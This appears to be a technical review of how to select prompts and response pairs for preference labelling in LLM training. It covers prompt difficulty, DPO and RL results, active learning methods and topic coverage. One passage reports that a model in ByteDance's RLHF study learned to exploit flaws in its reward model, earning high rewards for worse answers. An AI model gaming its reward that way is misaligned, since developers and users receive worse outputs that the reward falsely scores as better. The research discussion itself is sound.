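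A model's internal activations may predict difficulty better than the ratings it gives when asked. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained simple predictors on these activations. The predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics, but only 0.58 with difficulty scores based on other language models' attempts at school mathematics problems. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of problems differ, but it suggests that a model's activations predict difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models.

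Complexity scores also poorly predict which data will produce a better model. *OpenDataArena* (2025) fine-tuned models on more than 120 datasets and found almost no relationship between the complexity of a dataset's prompts and the fine-tuned models' performance. In mathematics, performance had a correlation of −0.51 with the clarity of the prompts and 0.81 with the length of the responses. These were supervised datasets, where the model learns to imitate the responses, so the quality of the responses matters a great deal. Prompts may matter more in preference training, where the policy often generates both responses.

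To check whether a text score finds prompts the policy handles badly, a developer can sample five responses to each of 200 prompts with checkable answers and compare the pass rates of the highest-scoring prompts with the rest. At a hypothetical $0.002 per response, this costs $2. If the highest-scoring prompts don't have clearly lower pass rates, the score may still help remove greetings and fragments, but the developer shouldn't use it to find the policy's weaknesses.

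## Whether hard prompts help or harm training

A developer who knows which prompts the policy handles badly must still decide whether to label more or fewer of them. In DPO experiments on small models, hard prompts have mostly helped less than easy ones. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, hard prompts often help more, as long as the policy sometimes solves them. The evidence on large models is limited and mixed.

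### The two arguments

The case for hard prompts has three premises:

1. The policy has more room to improve on prompts it answers badly.
2. Training on preference labels for those prompts achieves some of that improvement.
3. The improvement carries over to other prompts.

Critics reject premise 2. If the policy wrote both responses and can't answer the prompt, the chosen response is bad too, so the policy has no good answer to learn from. Judges may also find two bad responses harder to compare, which would make more of the labels wrong.

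Prompt D, the olympiad proof, fits this description. All five proofs fail, and their rewards differ by at most 0.1. Suppose the reward model's estimate of the difference between two responses is typically off by one point. It would score the wrong response higher 46% of the time when the true difference is 0.1, but 2% of the time when the true difference is 2. *Less is More* recommends pairs with a wide gap partly because noisy labels weaken DPO training.

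But this kind of noise depends on how far apart the responses are in quality, not on how bad they are. Prompt C, "Fix it please", has a mean reward of only 0.2, but its best and worst responses are 6 points apart, so the label is almost certain to be right. Noisy labels are therefore a reason to avoid hard prompts only when the responses are also close in quality. Even then, the policy can learn from a comparison of two failed proofs if one gets further and the judge notices.

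### Mean reward as a measure of difficulty

Xiao and colleagues carried out the most direct test of hard prompts in DPO. They released it in 2025 and published it at a conference in July 2026. Their measure of difficulty is the mean reward of N sampled responses:

D(x) = (1/N) · [ r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_N) ]

A low value means a hard prompt. They used ten samples per prompt, UltraFeedback's prompts and a Skywork reward model.

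This measure compares reward levels between prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how those levels compare, so the ranking could have been arbitrary, but it was fairly stable. Rankings from Skywork and ArmoRM, which differ in training data and loss, had a correlation of 0.72. Rankings based on two different policies had a correlation of 0.68, and more than 9,000 prompts, about 59% of each policy's hardest quarter, were in the hardest quarter for both.

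Xiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of 800 of the questions, 200 from each quarter of the ranking. Its ratings, sorted into four groups, matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases. This agreement is surprisingly high, given that GPT-4o rated the questions and not the policy's answers. Its ratings matched one policy's ranking better than another policy's results did.

In a footnote, Xiao and colleagues misread a statistical test as support for using ten samples. They compared the distributions of mean rewards from ten and from 20 samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and found a p-value below 0.05, which is evidence that the distributions differ. The difference may be too small to matter, since with about 61,000 prompts the test can detect a gap of under one percentage point in the cumulative distributions. But even identical distributions wouldn't show that each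 prompt keeps its place in the ranking. Comparing the rankings from two separate sets of ten samples would test that.

### What happened when models trained on hard prompts

Xiao and colleagues trained each policy on the hardest quarter of the prompts, then on equally large random draws from the other three quarters. For each prompt, they paired the best and worst of five responses. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and those for the easier prompts are averages of three runs.

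| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts | Output length after hard prompts | Output length after easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 | 1,502 | 2,112 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 1,718 | 2,031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 2,059 | 2,221 |

Hard prompts alone improved every policy. They helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did, but helped Llama almost as much. Tulu's 5.3-point gap between easier and hard prompts is probably real, since its three runs on easier prompts ranged from 28.2 to 30.8, although there was only one run on hard prompts.

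The stronger claim is that adding hard prompts to easy ones harms training. When Xiao and colleagues removed the hardest quarter of the prompts, Tulu and Mistral both improved slightly. At the least, those prompts added nothing and used a quarter of the training compute. When they trained on each quarter separately, scores rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest.

Some of Tulu's gap in win rate could come from output length. After training on hard prompts, outputs were 29% shorter for Tulu, 15% for Mistral and 7% for Llama, and the gaps in win rate follow the same order. Correcting for length may not fully remove this effect. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, one model's concise and verbose answers still differed by almost ten points after the correction.

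Length is a less likely explanation for the paper's main positive result, which comes from training on only the easiest 30% of prompts:

| Policy and reward model | All prompts | Random 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Skywork | 34.4 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Tulu, ArmoRM | 36.4 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Tulu, RM-RB2 | 37.6 | 35.0 | 40.1 |
| Mistral, Skywork | 29.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 |

With RM-RB2, a third reward model, the easiest 30% of prompts produced a win rate five points higher than the random 30%, although average output lengths were similar (2,096 and 2,044 characters). The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiao and colleagues tested keeping 10% to 50% of the prompts and found that 30% scored best on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark used to measure the gains. On Arena-Hard, the easiest 30% beat the random 30% by 6.0 points for Tulu and 2.9 for Mistral, but beat the full dataset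 by only 1.3 and 1.9 points, which is within the benchmark's margin of error.

This may be the same effect that RIP relies on. A prompt with a high mean reward usually has a decent worst response too, and RIP got most of its benefit from filtering by the worst response. Neither method distinguishes a prompt that is too hard from one that is badly written.

Xiao and colleagues also tried improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts. Taking the best of 20 samples instead of the best of five gave Tulu scores of 33.6 and 33.2 in two settings, compared with 34.4 without the change. Using responses from Llama 3 70B gave 34.4 in one setting and 26.1 in the other. They conclude that the problem is the policy's capacity, not the quality of the chosen responses.

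The experiments don't establish that. When all 20 proofs for a prompt like D fail, even the best one is wrong. Llama 3 70B can write better answers, but they are off-policy, so DPO may mostly teach Tulu how the two models differ in style. Tulu's outputs were longest, at 2,659 characters, in the setting where its score fell to 26.1. A better test would use good responses in Tulu's own style, such as answers it writes after a hint.

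### Studies that rank pairs

Several other studies support training on easy examples, but they rank pairs of responses instead of prompts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder to learn. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the chosen response. They did this in 40 runs, which covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

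Measuring this for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, so Selective DPO uses validation loss instead. It splits the data in half, trains a model with DPO on each half, and computes each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. It does this for three random splits, training six models, and averages each pair's three losses. It then trains on the pairs with the lowest average loss. Training the six models takes about as much compute as three runs on the full dataset.

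Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The paper's headline gains of "9–16%" come from these raw win rates, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. With length control, the gains were smaller but still large, at 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. However, the DPO baselines come from an earlier paper, and the comparison doesn't include models trained on a random half of the data.

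A high validation loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose the model's implicit reward favours the better response by 2. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.13. If the labels are swapped, the loss is 2.13, about three times the loss on a pair the model can't separate at all (0.69). Some of the highest-loss pairs in the Argilla-7k dataset appear to have swapped labels. For example, one prompt asks the model to punctuate a sentence. The rejected response does that, while the chosen one goes on to describe the Alaskan coast at length.

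Gao and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. But flipping them all helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would make 70% wrong. They also used a reward model to correct labels selectively, which raised length-controlled win rates by less than a point. This is better evidence for their view, although the reward model could have missed many of the errors.

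Qi and colleagues recommend pairs with a small implicit reward gap, which are almost exactly the pairs Gao and colleagues discard. The validation loss rises as the implicit gap r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) falls, so the pairs with the highest loss have the smallest gap. Qi and colleagues also rank pairs by the signed gap rather than its absolute size, so the pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label come first. However, they assume in their gradient argument that there are no such pairs.

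Their rule nevertheless beat random selection for reward models as well as for DPO. For each of four datasets, reward models trained on the selected 10% scored 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench than those trained on a random 10%. For three of the four datasets, the models trained on the selected 10% scored below those trained on all the data.

The conflict is unresolved because the two studies used different models to compute the gap and kept different shares of the data (10% and 50%). Qi and colleagues did test a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and it did no better than random selection in DPO. But they describe it as selecting pairs with low reward-model uncertainty, which Selective DPO doesn't measure, and they kept only 10% of the data.

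Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the question in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true rewards. They call a pair easy if its responses are far apart in reward. Easy pairs worked better for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, particularly with smaller base models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. If the oracle also supplies the labels, wrong labels can't explain why easy pairs worked better. Easy pairs kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy.

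Other studies also found that pairs with wide score gaps give better training results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared random samples of 5,000 pairs and got higher AlpacaEval 2 scores from the samples with larger gaps, although it argues that small-gap pairs are still useful with a different training method. Lin et al., in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that larger gaps helped both reward models and DPO.

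None of this shows that a developer should label easy prompts. An easy prompt can produce hard pairs, and the reverse:

| | Prompt | Mean reward | Rank, easiest prompt first | Reward gap | Rank, easiest pair first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you an AI?" | 3.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| B | Mortgage explanation | 2.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | "Fix it please", nothing attached | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| D | Olympiad proof | −3.0 | 5 | 0.1 | 4= |
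| E | Friend's overdose | 2.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 4= |

Xiao and colleagues' rule would keep A first, while a preference for wide gaps would keep C first, though both favour "easy" data. The gap also depends on which two responses the developer picks. B's best and worst responses are 2 points apart, but its two best are only 0.5 apart, so a bad result with one pair doesn't justify dropping the prompt.

The methods of Gao and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues are also limited because both require knowing which response was chosen. A developer can therefore use them only after paying for the labels.

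### Whether capacity explains the conflict

The usual explanation for these conflicting findings is that the right difficulty depends on the policy's capacity, so stronger models can learn from harder data. Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models by fitting a curve to each model's performance as it trained on increasingly difficult pairs from Argilla-7k. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The trend is clear, but it covers only one model family and one dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

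Xiao and colleagues cite Llama's near-equal scores as further support. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu are the same size and share a base model, so comparing them can't show whether network size matters. They differ in how much training they had received after that, including preference training, which Tulu had not had. The result suggests that hard prompts do less damage once a policy is already a competent assistant.

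Reinforcement learning experiments show more clearly how the effect of difficulty depends on the model's ability. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO to train models on 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points when trained on the hardest tenth, 35 on a random tenth and 8 on the easiest. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B gained 40, 39 and 37 points respectively.

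The difference comes from how often a group of responses contains both successes and failures. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 34% of training steps on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest, since it consistently solved the easy ones. Llama still failed some of the easy problems, so it could learn from them too.

These models can still sometimes solve the hardest tenth of GSM8K problems. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), three maths models did best when trained on problems they sometimes solved. Training only on the hard subset, which included problems they never solved, lowered their scores by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points. A problem that counts as hard in one pool can therefore count as medium in another.

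This account applies only partly to preference labels. Unlike GRPO, DPO still updates the policy at full strength when every response to a prompt fails, so prompts that are too hard for the policy can do more harm with DPO.

Results on larger models conflict. Yu and colleagues found that filtering prompts with RIP raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena-Hard score by 12.4 points. If a large model could learn from prompts it answers badly, removing them shouldn't have helped so much. But the prompts came from WildChat, where a low reward often means a broken prompt, so the test doesn't separate hard prompts from broken ones.

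The best large-scale evidence for hard prompts comes from ByteDance, in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team had a million prompts and collected five million more, but adding all the new prompts brought no improvement. Their method, Pre-PPO, adds only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards. In a model with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the average test score from 34.0 to 35.1. In a model with about 25 billion parameters, adding 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than adding 10%.

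Difficulty may not be the reason. For about 90% of the new prompts, the model's response got a higher reward than a reference answer, but when the researchers read these responses, many were worse. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, so choosing low-reward prompts partly meant avoiding prompts where the reward was wrong. The researchers also used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, rather than DPO, and chose the prompts using the smaller model's scores.

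The capacity explanation is therefore plausible, but the direct evidence for it in DPO covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters. A developer with a larger policy can repeat Xiao and colleagues' first experiment on it before buying labels. This means using a reward model to label 5,000 of the hardest prompts and 5,000 random ones, then training on each set separately. At the invented price of $0.002 per response, sampling five responses to each prompt would cost $100, not including the two training runs. If training on the hard prompts gives much worse results, the developer should read a sample of them before dropping any, because faulty prompts need rewriting, while sound ones may only need a better preferred response.

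## Choosing prompts the reward model is unsure about

Reward spread and policy difficulty both depend on how good the policy's responses are. A developer training a reward model may care more about what that model hasn't learned yet. Melikidze and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Labels on the right prompts should therefore reduce it, but more labels can't remove uncertainty caused by real disagreement between judges.

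A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same labels, from different random starting points, and see where they disagree. Let p_k be the k-th model's predicted probability that y₁ beats y₂. Let H be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. A measure called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is

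U(x, y₁, y₂) = H(average of the p_k) − average of the H(p_k)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one of the models turned out to be right. Here are some invented predictions from four reward models:

| | Pair of responses | Four predictions | Difference in average score | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
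| C | Best and worst guesses at "Fix it please" | 99.8% each | 6 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A | Two versions of "yes" | 50% each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | Call an ambulance first, or first ask what the friend took | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

PVar would rank prompt C first because it has a wide spread and E last because it has none, even though C has no epistemic uncertainty and E has a lot. Averaging the four models' scores also hides the difference between A and E, although a doctor's label would settle E and no label would settle A.

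### Ranking prompts by response entropy

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed an early rule for DPO. It ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, estimated from N samples:

H(x) ≈ −(1/N) · [ log π(y₁|x) + … + log π(y_N|x) ]

This entropy measures how unsure the policy is about what to write, not how unsure a reward model is about which response is better. The policy might answer prompt E in nearly the same words every time while the reward models disagree about whether that answer is good. The estimate also favours prompts with long answers, because log π(y|x) sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If each token contributes equally, a prompt with 300-token answers gets six times the entropy of one with 50-token answers.

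In the full method, entropy is only the first filter. For a task of summarising Reddit posts, each round went as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and keep the 2,048 with the highest entropy, using eight samples per prompt.
2. Sample two responses to each remaining prompt.
3. Keep the 128 pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.
4. Have GPT-4 label those pairs, then run DPO again from the original model on all the labels so far.

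Because each prompt has only one pair, choosing pairs in Step 3 also decides which prompts get labels. The step picks the pairs on which the implicit reward is most confident, the opposite of choosing by uncertainty. Muldrew and colleagues do this because a label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large update.

That argument holds only if the policy is often wrong. Suppose the implicit reward gives one response a 90% chance of winning. The DPO update then has a weight of 0.1 if the judge agrees and 0.9 if the judge disagrees. If the prediction is right 90% of the time, the average weight is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a pair the policy scores equally. The confident pair gets the larger average weight only if the judge disagrees with the prediction more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues found many confidently wrong predictions among the pairs their rule selected,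 but such errors should become rarer as the policy learns.

They tested the rules on small models, with about 800 million parameters, and used GPT-4 to measure win rates. These are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of 0.4 to 1.2 points:

| Selection rule | Positive film reviews, 768 labels | Reddit summaries, 512 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88% | 56% |
| Entropy | 89% | 58% |
| Implicit reward difference | 90% | 60% |
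| Entropy, then implicit reward difference | 92% | 59% |

Choosing prompts by entropy alone was little better than choosing them at random. In all eight comparisons, made at different numbers of labels, it ranged from two points worse to two points better, and averaged 0.6 points better. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using only the implicit reward difference, because entropy adds complexity without a consistent benefit.

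The paper doesn't report how many labels the two-stage rule saves, but its results on film reviews imply a saving of about a third. The rule reached 89% with 512 labels, while random choice reached 88% with 768. On the summaries, random choice gained only five points between 128 and 512 labels, too little to estimate a saving reliably.

Oh and colleagues later tested a similar two-stage rule against random choice in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. *CoAct* (2026) also uses Muldrew and colleagues' rules as baselines, but it reverses the original by selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, so its results are weak evidence of how well the original rule works.

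### A case where random choice fails

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a reward model badly wrong about some of them. The theorem concerns the prompt with the largest shortfall, which is the reward of the prompt's best response minus the reward of the response that the trained policy picks.

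Their example has N prompts, each with two possible responses, the first of which is always better. A pair of numbers, z, describes how the two responses differ. Every prompt has z = (1, 0) except one, which has z = (−½, √3/2). The true reward difference is z·θ*, where θ* = α(½, √3/2), so it equals α/2 for every prompt. They set α = 2 log(N − 1), so the judge almost always picks the better response.

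With 10,000 prompts, α/2 is about 9.2. If a developer labels 100 random prompts, the sample has a 99% chance of missing the odd prompt, and every label has a 99% chance of being correct at once. If both happen, the reward model is trained only on pairs that differ in the first number, so the best fit within the allowed size is θ = (α, 0). This fit gives the right answer on the ordinary prompts but predicts −9.2 for the odd one, where the true value is +9.2. The policy therefore picks the worse response on the odd prompt, with a shortfall of 9.2.

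Active Preference Optimization (APO) avoids this by measuring how unfamiliar each pair is:

b(z) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = λI + the sum of σ′(z_s·θ) z_s z_sᵀ over the labelled pairs

H measures how much the labels have covered each direction of feature space, starting from a small constant λ. The slope σ′ is ¼ for a 50% prediction and close to zero for a near-certain one, so a predictable label adds little to H. At each step, APO finds the pair with the highest b for each prompt, then labels the pair with the highest b overall. It refits the reward model after every label, and the final policy uses the average of all the fits. In the example, labelling one ordinary prompt leaves the second number unmeasured, so APO would label the odd prompt next.

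The lasting shortfall affects only one prompt in 10,000, so the average shortfall over the pool is less than 0.001. It could still matter if the odd prompt were something like E, but it would not show up in a benchmark average. The shortfall also lasts only while there are few labels relative to prompts. After 10,000 random draws, there is a 63% chance that the developer has labelled the odd prompt at least once. Das and colleagues call the problem trivial once there are more labels than prompts.

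### Where the guarantee breaks down

Das and colleagues also prove that APO's worst shortfall shrinks as the number of labels T grows. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the size of θ, their bound is proportional to

d · √(κ / T)

where d is the number of features and κ is the largest possible value of 1/σ′. In their own example, κ is about 100 million, so with 100 labels this expression equals 2,000. The shortfall can't exceed 9.2, so the bound doesn't show that APO does well there, even though following its steps does.

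The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, such as the final layer of a language model. Developers often train the whole network, which changes the features and makes H out of date. The expression also falls slowly when there are many features. With 4,096 features and κ at its minimum of 4, it reaches 1 only after 67 million labels.

The proof also assumes that the features have length at most one. A developer can rescale them to fit, but the reward differences must be small too, because κ can grow exponentially with the size of θ. The difference of 6 between C's best and worst responses makes κ at least 405. Finally, the proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels from a single reward function, which doesn't describe a group of annotators with different tastes.

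APO can still work without the guarantee, and it did well in a simple test. Das and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label film reviews by how positive they were, then trained GPT-2 reward models on pairs from a pool of 5,000. The model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%, which had eight times as many labels. But the models had to learn only one simple quality, and the labels contained no human disagreement.

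A second test used HH-RLHF prompts and a model with 2 billion parameters. With the same number of labels, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained with random selection on 60% of prompts. Das and colleagues had filled more than half of the training pool with pairs whose responses scored about the same, to make careful selection more important. APO's advantage might have been smaller on a random sample of HH-RLHF.

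Both experiments used a batch version of APO that ranks existing pairs, so it chooses each prompt together with its two responses. It updates its uncertainty estimates only after each batch, so it can fill a batch with pairs that are all unfamiliar in the same way.

### Avoiding near-duplicates

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of repetition can cancel out the benefit of choosing by uncertainty. They used BALD to select pairs of Reddit summaries, 320 at a time. The first batch included some prompts more than ten times, and only about 70% of the prompts in later batches were distinct. BALD did no better than random choice on this dataset.

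Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected:

score = U(x, y₁, y₂) + β · [ log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d ]

D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt x to its 13th-nearest neighbour in feature space, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of selected prompts within that neighbourhood, and ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The best settings were β = 0.01 and d = 1. With these, the first selected prompt in x's neighbourhood lowers x's score by 0.01, and the second lowers it by another 0.005.

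The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Run the language model once over all prompts and responses, and store its final-layer features.
2. Train several small networks on the stored features of the labelled pairs.
3. Use their disagreement to compute U for every unlabelled pair.
4. Pick the pair with the highest score, update n(x) for its neighbours, and repeat until the batch has 320 pairs.
5. Buy the labels and return to step 2.

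BAL-PM therefore chooses pairs, but the bonus depends only on the prompt. To reach the same accuracy as random choice, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were not in the training data. With 24,000 labels, it matched a preference model trained on all 92,858. These labels came from people, unlike those in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments.

The saving may be smaller in other pools. The Reddit pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with between six and seven pairs for each, so BALD had many chances to select the same prompt again. A developer with one pair per prompt can't select the same prompt twice, although near-duplicates could still be a problem. Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted human choices, but didn't train a policy with it. They warn that the bonus could favour nonsense prompts if these are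 scattered across feature space.

The type of uncertainty also matters, since replacing U with total uncertainty in their experiments made the results much worse. Annotators in such datasets typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons, so a rule based on total uncertainty selects many pairs like A's for labeling.

The quality of the uncertainty estimates also matters. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods of estimating uncertainty. It finds that most earlier studies tried only one method and could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. The published savings may therefore depend as much on the reward model as on the selection rule.

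### Optimal design and settled preferences

APO's uncertainty measure comes from optimal design, a branch of statistics that studies how to choose which measurements to take. G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction error over all the options, and D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region likely to contain the true parameters.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use this approach to select all the pairs before collecting any labels, which suits developers who send annotators one large batch. The method chooses pairs from several responses to each prompt, so it selects prompts only indirectly. Its guarantee assumes that the feature vectors and the reward parameter vector each have a length of at most one. Rewards can then differ by at most 2, so no judge could prefer one response to another more than 88% of the time,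 a limit that prompt C exceeds.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that the classical criteria are wrong for preference labels because they measure how uncertain a reward difference is, but not whether its sign is already clear. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair of responses and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A classical rule would select the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the sign of its difference is almost certainly positive and the sign for the other pair is still unclear.

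The paper's greedy rule therefore selects the pair with the largest value of

width of the error margin − | estimated reward difference |

This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. With only one pair per prompt, the rule also chooses prompts.

In one example, d prompts have unrelated features, and the true reward difference between the two responses is 1 for every prompt except one, where it is a small number ε. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, a G-optimal method needs d/ε² labels to find the better response to every prompt, while the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 prompts and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels. The G-optimal method needs more because it keeps labelling all the prompts equally until it has found the better response to the one with the smallest difference.

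Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal. Half of those 200 labels go to a prompt whose two responses differ by only 0.1. Under Das and colleagues' measure, choosing the worse response to that prompt loses only 0.1 in reward, so a developer might reasonably leave it unsettled. The greedy rule could also use many labels on prompts like A, because an interval around zero stays unsettled until it is very narrow.

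Reward models trained on prompts chosen by the new rule predicted human choices in HH-RLHF more accurately than those trained using APO, D-optimal design or three other methods, on average over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that. The new rule also performed best when the reward models picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. All of these experiments trained a linear reward model on fixed features, as the theory assumes.

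### One budget for several objectives

One response can be both more helpful and more harmful than another, so some developers collect a separate label for each objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shares one label budget between the objectives. After a first round that splits the budget equally, the method scores every combination of a response pair and an objective, and it chooses pairs rather than prompts.

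The score is the product of two quantities. The first is the difference between the policy's current preference and a small model's prediction of the label for that objective, which is close to the weight p* − p_θ in the expected DPO gradient. The second measures how unfamiliar the resulting update would be for that objective. The score is zero if both the policy and the small model predict 50%, so the method favors prompts whose labels would change the policy, rather than prompts whose labels are merely uncertain.

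With 1,800 labels and a 9-billion-parameter model, this method reached an average reward of 10.7 on a dataset labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 9.4 for random choice and 8.6 for APO. APO was also worse than random choice for the other two models on that dataset. On two datasets with four or five objectives, where average rewards were roughly 68 to 80, every method was within about 0.7 points of random choice. Reward models both supplied the labels and scored the results, so it isn't clear whether human judges would see the same gains.

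Ding, Gao and colleagues (*Who Should We Listen to More?*, 2026) divide a labeling budget between people instead of objectives. Each query asks one person to choose between two fixed responses to a prompt, and an AI model guesses the labels that the developer doesn't buy. Their rule prioritizes labels where the guess is likely to be wrong, with extra weight for people whose preferences the AI model predicts badly. Unlike Vu and colleagues' rule, it gives a high score to a label for which every model predicts 50/50 odds, because buying that label replaces a guess in the training data. In experiments with simulated people and preferences, buying 20% of the labels closed 75–86% of the gap in prediction quality between policies trained only on AI guesses and those trained only on true labels.

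## Coverage of topics and tasks

Most of the rules described so far score each prompt or pair separately, so the whole label budget can go to one kind of request. BAL-PM is a partial exception because it gives a bonus to unusual prompts. Coverage is how well the labelled prompts represent the requests that matter to the developer. Measuring it requires a target distribution, which assigns a weight to each topic or task.

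### Three possible targets

The weights can be based on what users ask, what the developer wants the model to handle, or where bad answers would do the most harm. This example uses invented numbers for five topics. The last column multiplies a topic's share of traffic by the harm a bad answer would do, which assumes that bad answers are equally common in every topic.

| Topic | Share of traffic | Target for a business assistant | Cost of a bad answer | Share of expected harm |
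|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 49% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| Explanations and facts | 25% | 25% | 2 | 21% |
| Role-play | 16% | 0% | 1 | 7% |
| Code | 9% | 45% | 3 | 11% |
| Medical emergencies | 1% | 0% | 100 | 41% |

A set of 1,000 prompts would contain 10 emergencies like prompt E under the first target, none under the second and about 410 under the third. But the third target depends heavily on a guess. If the harm of a bad answer in an emergency were set at 1,000 instead of 100, emergencies would make up 88% of the set.

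A developer without many users has to use prompts from another service's users, which may be quite different from those its own users would write. On the Chatbot Arena site, 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site that the French government launched for French speakers because large preference datasets are rare outside English. Logs also go out of date. NVIDIA took the prompts for one dataset from conversation logs that ended in April 2023 and April 2024, leaving out any with inputs over 4,000 words. *HelpSteer3* (2025) acknowledges that users' hardest requests have become more complex since then.

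Some tasks are rare in such data because volunteers don't enjoy writing the prompts. *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, used commissioned or generated prompts for tasks such as summarisation and extraction. These prompts need a long reference text, and volunteers had contributed few of them to Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset.

### Ways to reach a target

The most direct method is a taxonomy with quotas. The developer lists the topics, has a person or a model assign each prompt to one, and decides how many labels to collect for each topic. A selection rule such as PVar can then choose prompts within each topic without changing the overall mix. If a topic has too few prompts, the developer has to find or write more.

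A quota for a broad category, such as code, can still leave some subcategories with few prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled code prompts by programming language, in proportions close to those in their source. Python made up 38.2% of the 8,857 code samples and Rust 1.1%, or about 100 samples.

Tagging, as in InsTag, doesn't need a list of topics in advance. The developer goes through the tagged pool and keeps a prompt if it has a tag that the selected prompts don't have yet. Since one prompt can have several tags, adding prompts for a rare tag also adds more of the tags that usually appear with it.

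Clustering needs neither topics nor tags. Wang and colleagues used it for HelpSteer2, with a program called BERTopic:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists.
2. The program compresses the lists and groups prompts that lie close together. This produced about 1,000 topics.
3. The developer draws the same number of prompts from each topic.

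Sampling equally from each cluster keeps repetitive requests from dominating. For example, WildChat's tens of thousands of requests for Midjourney prompts might form a few clusters out of 1,000. But a cluster of broken prompts gets as many labels as a useful one, and prompts that fit no cluster need separate treatment. Embeddings can also group prompts by subject instead of task, putting "translate this lease" next to "summarise this lease".

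To match logged traffic, a developer can sample at random from the logs after removing duplicates and automated messages. If the prompts come from another pool, each prompt's weight should be its topic's share of traffic divided by that topic's share of the pool. For example, if code makes up 9% of traffic and 36% of the pool, a code prompt gets a weight of ¼.

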